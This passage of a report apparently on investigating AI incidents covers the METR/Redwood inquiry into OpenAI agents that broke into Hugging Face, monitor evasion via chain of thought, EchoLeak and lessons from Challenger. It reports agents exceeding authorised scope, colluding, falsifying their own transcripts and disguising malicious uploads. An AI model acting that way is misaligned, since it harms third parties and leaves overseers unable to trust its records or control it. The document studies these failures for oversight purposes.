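Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to be in a simulation. Models also make this claim outside tests, including in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic, according to an OpenAI figure the researchers cite.

The claim can also mislead monitors. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought convinced it that nothing real was at stake. With the chain of thought hidden, it flagged about half. But hiding the chain of thought would have made detection harder in the internal research model's case, where the monitor noticed the attack only because the model eventually wrote about the harm it had done. A developer would probably need to run the monitor both with and without the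 model's reasoning, and have a person review the cases where the results differ.

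## Assembling evidence quickly from outside the company

AISI and Anthropic took about three months to publish their main studies of Mythos 5's attack, and each was examining its own test or model. Governments, customers and other developers often need an answer sooner, from someone with less at stake. Researchers call this rapid evidence synthesis: collecting and weighing the available evidence in days or weeks to inform a decision. In the main AI example so far, the Hugging Face break-in was investigated by METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

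### The terms

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, worked in its offices for six days over three visits, and published their report on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how far they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI requested the last question.

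The list of excluded topics was at least as important. The investigators could not examine whether the break-in belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, and everything before 26 June or after 13 July. Those dates left out the message boards of May and the agents' return to OpenAI's network on 19 July.

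OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but not the general description of these terms. It allowed the report to include only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also cut some details about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

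A day before the agreement, METR had published an account of what a thorough investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. The August investigation was one of these narrower investigations.

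| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
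| A judgement on whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |

The investigators were probably hindered most by not having access to the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that the investigators could not rerun the incident on that model under different conditions. They had to infer the agents' motives almost entirely from what the agents had written at the time.

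### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started with a task impossible to solve in the permitted way, a fault that affected perhaps 30–40% of the test's targets.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as early accounts had said. Many could already produce the required answer, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. An AI model labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. When the model had to pick one main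 motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two leading motives overlap, because another agent's record might reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it. The finding is still useful for choosing a remedy. If the agents had only wanted answers, protecting the answers better might have been enough. But agents that already have an answer and want to convince an examiner will keep going despite better protection, so removing the impossible tasks and explaining the scoring would probably help more.

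The evidence that the agents knew they were out of bounds is stronger. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The investigators found no agent that decided the hack was an intended part of the task. A few agents observed limits. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it. It is hard to describe agents that recognised and obeyed such limits as simply confused about them.

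The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, but none of them alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Developers could fix at least the second problem by giving agents a channel for reports.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials. Besides trying to fool the scorer, agents often thought about how to get past automated security checks, but they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. Exceptions included agents that gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files sent to Hugging Face, which could have misled any employee who read the descriptions.

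An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the message board partly as instructions. This would not excuse agents that knew the attack was out of scope, but it might explain why so many joined so quickly. The investigators could not test this explanation because their investigation did not cover the effects of training.

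### What the return visits changed

OpenAI initially planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 selected transcripts. They received about 200 more during the visit, and the full contents of the message board late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

On their second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from their transcripts. They took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could inspect.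 This time they could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent.

Some important findings came only from the third visit. The investigators discovered that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they worked out how the large joint projects had developed. They also corrected a basic misreading of a word that appeared all over the message board. They had taken it for the name of a project phase, but it was the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

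A small sample can reveal common behaviour but will often miss rare behaviour. In some early searches, the investigators used only 10 to 30 transcripts. If 7% of transcripts contain falsified entries, a random sample of 10 has about a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of including none of them, and a sample of 30 has about an 11% chance. A sample of 10 would almost never miss something that most agents did, such as acknowledging that an attack was out of scope. Sample size was only part of the problem. An early search for deception did not pick up the falsified entries, and a later search of about 285 transcripts looked specifically for deception aimed at people.

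The sequence also suggests that outsiders can get better access by measuring what is missing, because a measured gap of 70% is harder to ignore than a general complaint about access. On 3 August, the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would take too long. It provided most of the data after receiving a draft that warned that important events might be missing. The company may also have wanted the fuller picture for its own use, as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

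### Using an AI model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if the average were one million, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them. The investigators therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

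GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators worried about ordinary mistakes, bias and deliberate deception.

They caught several mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified entries missed some by the agent that had started the main message board, so the true figure is probably above 7%.

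A more troubling problem was bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have made the act sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved of the act.

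This bias weakens the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because a lenient reader is likely to overlook signs of deception. The conclusion that agents knew the attack was out of scope is more secure, because the reader found evidence for it despite being lenient, and the investigators could check the quoted passages themselves.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They could not rule out that reading about agents that colluded had made the model more inclined to protect those agents. A model from another developer would be less likely to have the same habits, although it might have its own. Investigators could also plant transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the model reports. If it found 15 out of 20 planted cases of deception, they would know to treat its counts as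 too low. The message-tracing exercise was similar, but it measured whether the data was complete, not how well the model had read it.

Despite these problems, the investigators said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. They were less confident in the result than they would be for a simpler incident whose records people could read through themselves.

### The dispute over independence

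The terms drew criticism, including from the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Critics thought that three people and six days were far too few, and that the excluded questions mattered most. Some argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and the AI model, and could remove passages. OpenAI could also decline to invite the investigators back, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

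The investigators acknowledged this pressure, writing that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this had influenced decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. They argued that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" because OpenAI had brought outsiders in while its own investigation was still running, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice extended their access.

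The report includes findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI, such as the agents' open admissions that the attack was out of scope. This is some evidence that the company did not use its powers to suppress bad news about the models. But the agreement had already excluded most of the questions that could have produced bad news about OpenAI's management, including how well its safeguards and response had worked, so the report is better evidence about the agents than about the company.

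The value of this precedent depends on what companies copy from it. Giving outsiders early access and full transcripts would be better than a company investigating itself in private. But if it also becomes normal for companies to choose the questions, the exercise could make a stricter inquiry look unnecessary. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, pointed out that nuclear and aircraft companies also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders still get access to their systems.

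Outside investigators also depend on employees who will talk to them. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed had been involved in investigating the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Whether or not the allegation is true, a future agreement should state in writing what staff may tell investigators, so that they don't have to guess which answers could get them fired.

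### The records an investigator needs

Better terms would achieve little if the evidence no longer existed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of an incident into system factors (such as training data and the developer's standing instructions), contextual factors (such as the task and the available tools), and cognitive errors, where the agent overlooks, misunderstands or misjudges something. To test these explanations, an investigator needs:

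- Activity logs: the prompts, outside information, chains of thought and actions, with times and the identity of the model
- System documents and access: the exact version of the model, a history of changes to it, and in severe cases the ability to run it again
- Information about tools: what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and what errors occurred

By this standard, the Hugging Face investigators had good activity logs, although they had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because the transcripts didn't include them. They could say a lot about context and the agents' mistaken beliefs, but they had almost no information about training, which OpenAI later identified as part of the cause.

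Outsiders lacked these records for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They would have needed its chain of thought to find out.

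Because such logs often contain private information, Ezell and colleagues recommend that public reports include only redacted extracts, while companies keep the full versions for investigators. They suggest that companies store logs for an initial period and extend it when an incident needs further study. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. It evidently still had the transcript of the false police tip when it noticed the problem more than two months later. If a customer's agent had sent the tip and the usual limit applied, the record might have been deleted by then. Anthropic also has agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default.

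### What aviation has that AI lacks

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. It is separate from the aviation regulator, decides for itself what to examine and can demand evidence. Like METR, it relies on the companies involved for technical knowledge. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts but do not take part in the analysis or write the conclusions. The board usually publishes a preliminary report of early facts within about a month, without naming a cause, and a final report a year or more later.

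The METR and Redwood report appeared about as quickly as an NTSB preliminary report but went much further by drawing conclusions about motive. Its terms did not provide for the longer investigation that would normally follow.

Aviation investigators also look for causes outside the cockpit. One widely used scheme, which Ezell and colleagues describe, sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The seven questions covered the first two categories fairly well. An air-accident investigator would also have asked why staff let the test continue in June and why they restarted it in July.

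Air accident investigators also have better physical evidence. A pilot cannot rewrite the flight recorder's data during a flight, whereas OpenAI's agents altered parts of their own transcripts. Investigators can usually examine another aircraft of the same type, but the main model in the July attack was locked away before METR arrived.

Aviation has a separate system for near misses. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and others report such events confidentially. NASA runs it because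 pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

A similar channel might have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI's responders learned that agents were passing messages through an internal server. Other developers could have checked their own servers weeks before the break-in became public. The AI industry has no widely trusted recipient for such reports, and employees who send them have no comparable protection. A report could also reveal an unrepaired security flaw, so the recipient would have to be more careful about publishing it than NASA usually needs to be. Because the reports would be voluntary, they could warn people about a hazard but, like METR's catalogue, could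 not show how common it was.

### How often quick reviews get it right

Medical researchers have studied how shortcuts affect a review's conclusions. A full systematic review, which tries to find and assess every relevant study of a question, often takes more than a year. For a rapid review, researchers might search only one database or leave out older studies.

Watt and colleagues (2008) compared rapid and full reviews of four surgical topics and found no large differences in their main conclusions. Four topics is a small sample, so a larger study by Marshall and colleagues, *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (2019), is more informative. They recalculated the main results of about 2,500 full reviews as if the reviewers had taken various shortcuts. Using only studies listed in the PubMed database changed the estimated effect by 20% or more in about one case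 in ten. Some other shortcuts did much worse. Depending on the shortcut, between 6.5% and 39% of results gained or lost statistical significance at the usual threshold.

A rapid review's findings are usually close to those of a full review, but how close depends on which steps the reviewers skip. Medical researchers can measure this because they have thousands of full reviews for comparison. They also work mostly with finished studies, written in a fairly standard form, that anyone can look up later. Someone investigating an AI incident often has only that incident, records that the company selects, and no full investigation to check the answer against.

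Early accounts of an incident can be checked against later ones. Anthropic replaced its first explanation of its models' break-ins with a harsher one after about two months. The METR and Redwood investigators' understanding changed substantially within three weeks. Two cases can't establish an error rate, but they are a reason to treat early accounts of motive as provisional. A follow-up to the August report could begin with evidence the investigators had already collected. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

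## Why organisations explain warnings away

An investigation can be quick and accurate and still change nothing if the people who receive its findings decide the danger is smaller than it looks. Most research on how this happens comes from spaceflight, war and industry. The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, had known for years about the fault that caused it.

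### The Challenger O-rings, flight by flight

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings at every joint kept the hot gas inside. The primary ring formed the seal and the secondary ring was a backup. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

The 1986 Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem with the booster joints back to 1977, when a test by Thiokol, which built the boosters, showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure when they should have closed. Engineers at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters called the design unacceptable, and one of their memos warned of "catastrophic failure", but NASA kept the design. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1997), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a more sympathetic account than critics who thought NASA had put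 its schedule ahead of safety. In her account, the engineers who certified the joint had test results and believed they understood how it worked.

NASA recovered the boosters after nearly every flight, so engineers could inspect the rings. Managers then held a series of readiness reviews before the next launch. Appendix H of the Commission's report compares the damage with what the reviewers said about it. On 12 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last, gas had eaten into at least one ring:

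| Flight | Deepest erosion (inches) | Other damage | How the reviews treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, November 1981 | 0.053 | – | Nobody raised it before the next flight. |
| 10, February 1984 | 0.040 | – | Managers first called erosion "acceptable". |
| 11, April 1984 | 0.034 | Heat on another ring | It did not reach the top-level review. |
| 12, August 1984 | 0.046 | Soot got past a primary ring for the first time. | Managers called the erosion "allowable". |
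| 15, January 1985 | 0.038 | Gas got past primary rings in four joints, and heat reached a secondary ring. | Managers called it an "acceptable risk". |
| 16, April 1985 | 0.068 | – | The Commission found no mention of it. |
| 17, April 1985 | 0.171 | A primary ring never sealed, and gas eroded the secondary ring behind it. | Managers blamed a weak leak test and listed the problem as "closed". |
| 18, June 1985 | 0.023 | Gas got past two primary rings. | The Commission found no mention of it. |
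| 20, August 1985 | 0.064 | – | "within experience base" |
| 22, October 1985 | 0.075 | Gas got past two primary rings. | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23, November 1985 | 0.039 | Gas got past a primary ring. | Managers told the top-level review that there were no anomalies. |
| 24, January 1986 | 0.011 | Gas got past a primary ring. | Managers reported no anomalies three days after launch. |

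Managers came to accept a wider range of damage over time, starting with a scorched primary ring, then gas leaking past that ring, and finally erosion of the backup. The erosion itself did not simply get deeper. The largest figures come from the joints at the nozzle. In the joints between segments, one of which destroyed Challenger, no ring had lost more than the 0.053 inches lost on the second flight.

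Each step had a technical argument behind it. After flight 10, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring with a cut of 0.095 inches still sealed. The calculation assumed that the primary ring would seal, but on flight 17 it failed to, and erosion reached nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that this should have cast doubt on the same analysis for the other joints. Managers instead raised the pressure of the leak test and carried on. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal hold until someone solved or explained the problem, but then waived it for six flights in a row.

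The managers also relied on the joint's second ring as a backup after NASA had officially stopped counting on it. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. More than two years later, briefings still cited the second ring as a reason to fly.

Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known abnormality because it has not yet caused a disaster. *System Effects* explains why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. After a flight with bad damage, later flights had less or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The worst damage seemed to require rare conditions, such as record cold in Florida. Eventually erosion was so common that it seemed normal for the joint. Schedules and tight budgets discouraged a long pause for a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

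Senior reviewers also depended on summaries from below, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy". An 18-page analysis from February 1985, which named low temperature as a factor, reached the top-level review as a single page that did not mention temperature. Vaughan seems too generous in maintaining that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and that only its seriousness was unclear. In a memo five weeks after the accident, the chief of the astronaut office wrote of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

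Not everyone came to accept the damage, and by 1985 some of the failure was that people who hadn't accepted it were overruled. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could cost lives. In October, a colleague began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked Brian Russell why he had drafted the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

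A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam from the same part of the fuel tank had come off on about 10% of the flights for which investigators had images. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared the engineers' growing record of anomalies that shuttles had survived to "an elastic waistband". The physicist Richard Feynman had described the Challenger decisions as Russian roulette, but the Board disagreed, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers thought they were safe. The repetition suggests that Challenger was not a one-off, but it is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it looks, because Vaughan worked on the Board's staff.

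### Near misses that feel like successes

NASA's managers were right that a safe landing is some evidence of safety, but they gave it too much weight. If each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of failing, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 38% of the time. A perfectly safe shuttle would succeed every time, so the record favoured perfect safety over that failure rate by less than three to one.

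Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested how people judge lucky escapes. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a fictional space mission manager who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but in one the mission succeeded, in another a flaw nearly ruined it but luck saved the spacecraft, and in a third the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager who lost the spacecraft.

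In a second set of experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. Everyone received the same data on failures, and all but the control group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it felt safer and chose the riskier course more often.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on whether the near miss looks like evidence of resilience or of vulnerability. A homeowner whose house is untouched by a hurricane may conclude that it is sturdy, but is more likely to leave next time if the storm drops a tree where the car usually stands. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, cruise holidays and oil drilling.

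Most of the evidence comes from hypothetical choices, but some comes from real companies. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that safety improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

Organisations learn little from many AI incidents. When a false murder tip from Anthropic's model landed in a spam folder, it was easy to conclude that the filter had worked.

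### Signals in noise, and disasters that incubate

People can also miss a warning they have never seen before, because they see so many others. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In September, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in each part of Pearl Harbor. After the attack, this looked like a request for a target map. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, which Japan also carried out.

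On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft, and the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from California. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had the relevant signals but could not separate them from the noise of irrelevant or misleading information. If that is right, collecting more information may not help, because it also adds noise.

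The sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into British accidents and concluded in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters usually follow an "incubation period", in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate without changing those beliefs. Different people know different parts of the story, and experts dismiss complaints from outsiders.

One of Turner's cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger years earlier. Their letters focused on fine, wet waste, and the Board eventually stopped dumping it there, but the heap remained unstable. Turner called a well-defined problem like this a decoy, because people who deal with it believe they have dealt with the danger.

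### The objection from hindsight

These accounts are open to a serious objection because they all begin with a disaster and work backwards. Once people know how events ended, the warnings that pointed to that ending stand out. Researchers also rarely count the warnings that people ignored without any harm. Every large project produces worried memos and odd readings, and an organisation that stopped for all of them would never finish anything. If people ignored warnings before 90% of disasters, but also during 80% of projects that went well, an ignored warning would be very weak evidence that a disaster was coming. On this view, NASA's managers made ordinary judgements under uncertainty, which researchers studied only because Challenger was lost.

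The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how strong the first of these effects is. Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four outcomes. Those who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average. Others, who read the same passage with a line added saying that the British had won, put it at 57%. False endings also raised estimates. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a probability of 38%, compared with 21% among those told no result. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they largely failed.

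Hindsight also affects blame. In a 1995 study by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants judged whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those deciding in advance thought it should. Among those told that a flood had happened, more than half found the city negligent for not paying. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, reports the Commission's view that managers had failed to prevent "a predictable accident". Some scepticism about the word "predictable" is reasonable, because the Commission already knew the outcome.

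The Challenger case still counts as evidence despite this objection. Boisjoly wrote his memo six months before the accident, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. NASA also halted flights for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, when the danger was plain, which provides a partial comparison group. This suggests that managers responded to how clear a danger was, as the airline study also found.

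On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the O-rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA managers made the mistake of comparing temperatures only for the flights with damage, and they saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, added the undamaged flights, using data NASA already had that night. Rings in the joints between booster segments had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. The joints were at 31°F (−1°C) when Challenger took off.

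The experiments on near misses avoid the objection because the researchers decided who saw which outcome. The objection applies most strongly to Wohlstetter and Turner, whose accounts show convincingly how people can miss a warning, but not how often people who miss one come to harm.

### Do these mechanisms explain OpenAI's decisions?

There is little evidence for judging whether these theories explain OpenAI's handling of its agents between May and July 2026. Outsiders know roughly what staff decided on each date, but rarely why. Vaughan had years of engineers' charts and memos to work from, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report included essentially no reasoning by its employees.

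Turner's account fits best. Different teams had different information, and OpenAI concedes that the leaders handling the July server takeover did not know what another team had seen in May. The server flaw also looks like what Turner calls a decoy. Staff repaired a well-defined technical fault and restarted the tests with the same models two days later. Some of the people in charge at OpenAI lacked the basic facts, whereas the people running NASA's booster project knew all about the erosion and misjudged it.

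The normalisation of deviance does not fit this case well. If standards had loosened each time an anomaly passed without disaster, the response should have become weaker. Staff let the test run after the June alert, but after the July alert they took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Standards may have slipped during training, where mild cheating was common. But OpenAI discovered only in its later review that more serious cheating had been increasing, so the increase is not evidence that staff knowingly accepted it. Evidence of normalisation would be a series of decisions like the one in the Challenger table.

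Near-miss bias could explain the restart on 7 July, since the takeover had done little visible harm and the repair seemed to work. But staff who had misunderstood the problem would have done the same, and no published document shows which explanation is right. Nobody can test the idea that staff overlooked the June alert among many similar ones either, because OpenAI has not said how many they were handling.

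There is better evidence for pressure to release models on time as an explanation, but it covers only one earlier decision, when executives turned down two employees' request for closer monitoring. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, attributes the whole affair to a "greedy company", but one decision is not enough to show that.

OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight is a fair defence for whoever saw one agent using a message board in May, but a weaker one for the June decision, because the responders already knew about the message board by then.

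Blaming organisational drift could let people off too lightly. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigations focused on the models' behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it, because they neglect management's decisions. The paper goes too far in rejecting the word "misaligned", given how many agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds, but it is right that managers chose the test conditions and the monitoring. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's whole system and still insisted that individuals remained accountable.

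### Practices that might help

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous technology with few accidents. They included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe the habits these organisations share in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Staff treat small failures as symptoms of a larger problem and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. In one well-known story, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and publicly commended the sailor the next day.

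The evidence that these habits prevent accidents is modest. The original researchers picked organisations with good records, but organisations with bad records might have had the same habits. A good record can also mislead. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear weapons command, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and found many alarming near misses. Better evidence comes from a 2007 study in which Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed nurses in 125 hospital units. Units whose nurses reported more of these habits had fewer medication errors and patient falls over the following months. But good management may explain both the habits and the better results.

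Reforms can also fade. After Challenger, the Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. According to Vaughan, the office NASA created never got that authority, and the local safety offices still got their funding from the programmes they checked. Budget cuts undid other improvements. An AI company with an internal safety team should expect the same pressure if the team's budget and computing power depend on the people whose models it examines.

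In experiments published in 1977, Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found that hindsight bias shrank when people had to explain how events could have turned out differently. Research on resilience and vulnerability suggests that an incident report should state what would have happened with slightly worse luck. A report on the false police tip, for example, might describe detectives pursuing an innocent person.

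It also seems sensible to write down before a test which observations will stop it, and to compare each anomaly with the original design rather than with the last anomaly that people tolerated. Nobody has shown that these practices work at an AI company. NASA's experience with launch constraints suggests that the people running a test should not be able to waive its stopping rules, because Mulloy could waive the constraint that he had imposed. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause an activity after a severe, unexplained alert would have the same flaw if the team running the test could decide that the alert was not severe.

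## Forecasting what an incident leads to

A warning is harder to explain away if somebody has already written down what it is likely to lead to. A consequence forecast is a probability estimate of what will follow from an incident or from a response to it. "This could get much worse" doesn't count, because no later event could prove it wrong.

### Turning an incident into questions

A usable forecast names an outcome, a date and a rule for deciding whether the outcome happened. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, posted such a question about the Hugging Face break-in. *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"* is about whether the agents took any of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In early September 2026, 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. The question will stay open until the end of the year unless somebody confirms a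 theft sooner.

Because the theft must be "confirmed", the answer is no if the agents took the weights and nobody ever found out. A forecaster who put the chance of theft at 14%, and the chance that a theft would be discovered in time at 50%, would also answer 7%.

Earlier forecasts can serve as a baseline. In April, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 14% chance, with a range of 5% to 25%, that a cyberattack or campaign would cause over $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027. Asking the same forecasters again after July would show how much the break-in had changed their minds.

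### The same question with and without a response

A forecaster can help an organisation decide whether to take a response by estimating the probability of an outcome with and without it. Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that its agents have got out of a test environment. It can pause all such tests for a month, or patch the hole and carry on. The question is whether its agents will break into another organisation by 30 June, according to a public statement from either side. A forecaster answers 6% with a pause and 20% without one. If both forecasts are right, pausing would prevent a break-in in 14 of every 100 such cases, which managers could weigh against the delay.

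The usual way to grade a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the company pauses and no break-in follows. The forecaster who said 6% scores 0.0036, and a colleague who said 30% scores 0.09. If a break-in had followed, they would have scored 0.88 and 0.49.

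One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, so graders average scores over many forecasts. If a break-in followed one of ten similar pauses, the forecaster who said 6% every time would average 0.092 and the colleague 0.130.

The 20% forecast gets no score, because the company paused and nobody will learn what would have happened otherwise. Even a forecaster with an excellent record on both kinds of case may be wrong about what pausing achieves. Suppose half of all such incidents are severe and half are mild, and that managers can tell which is which but the forecaster can't:

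| | Severe incident | Mild incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in without a pause | 40% | 4% |
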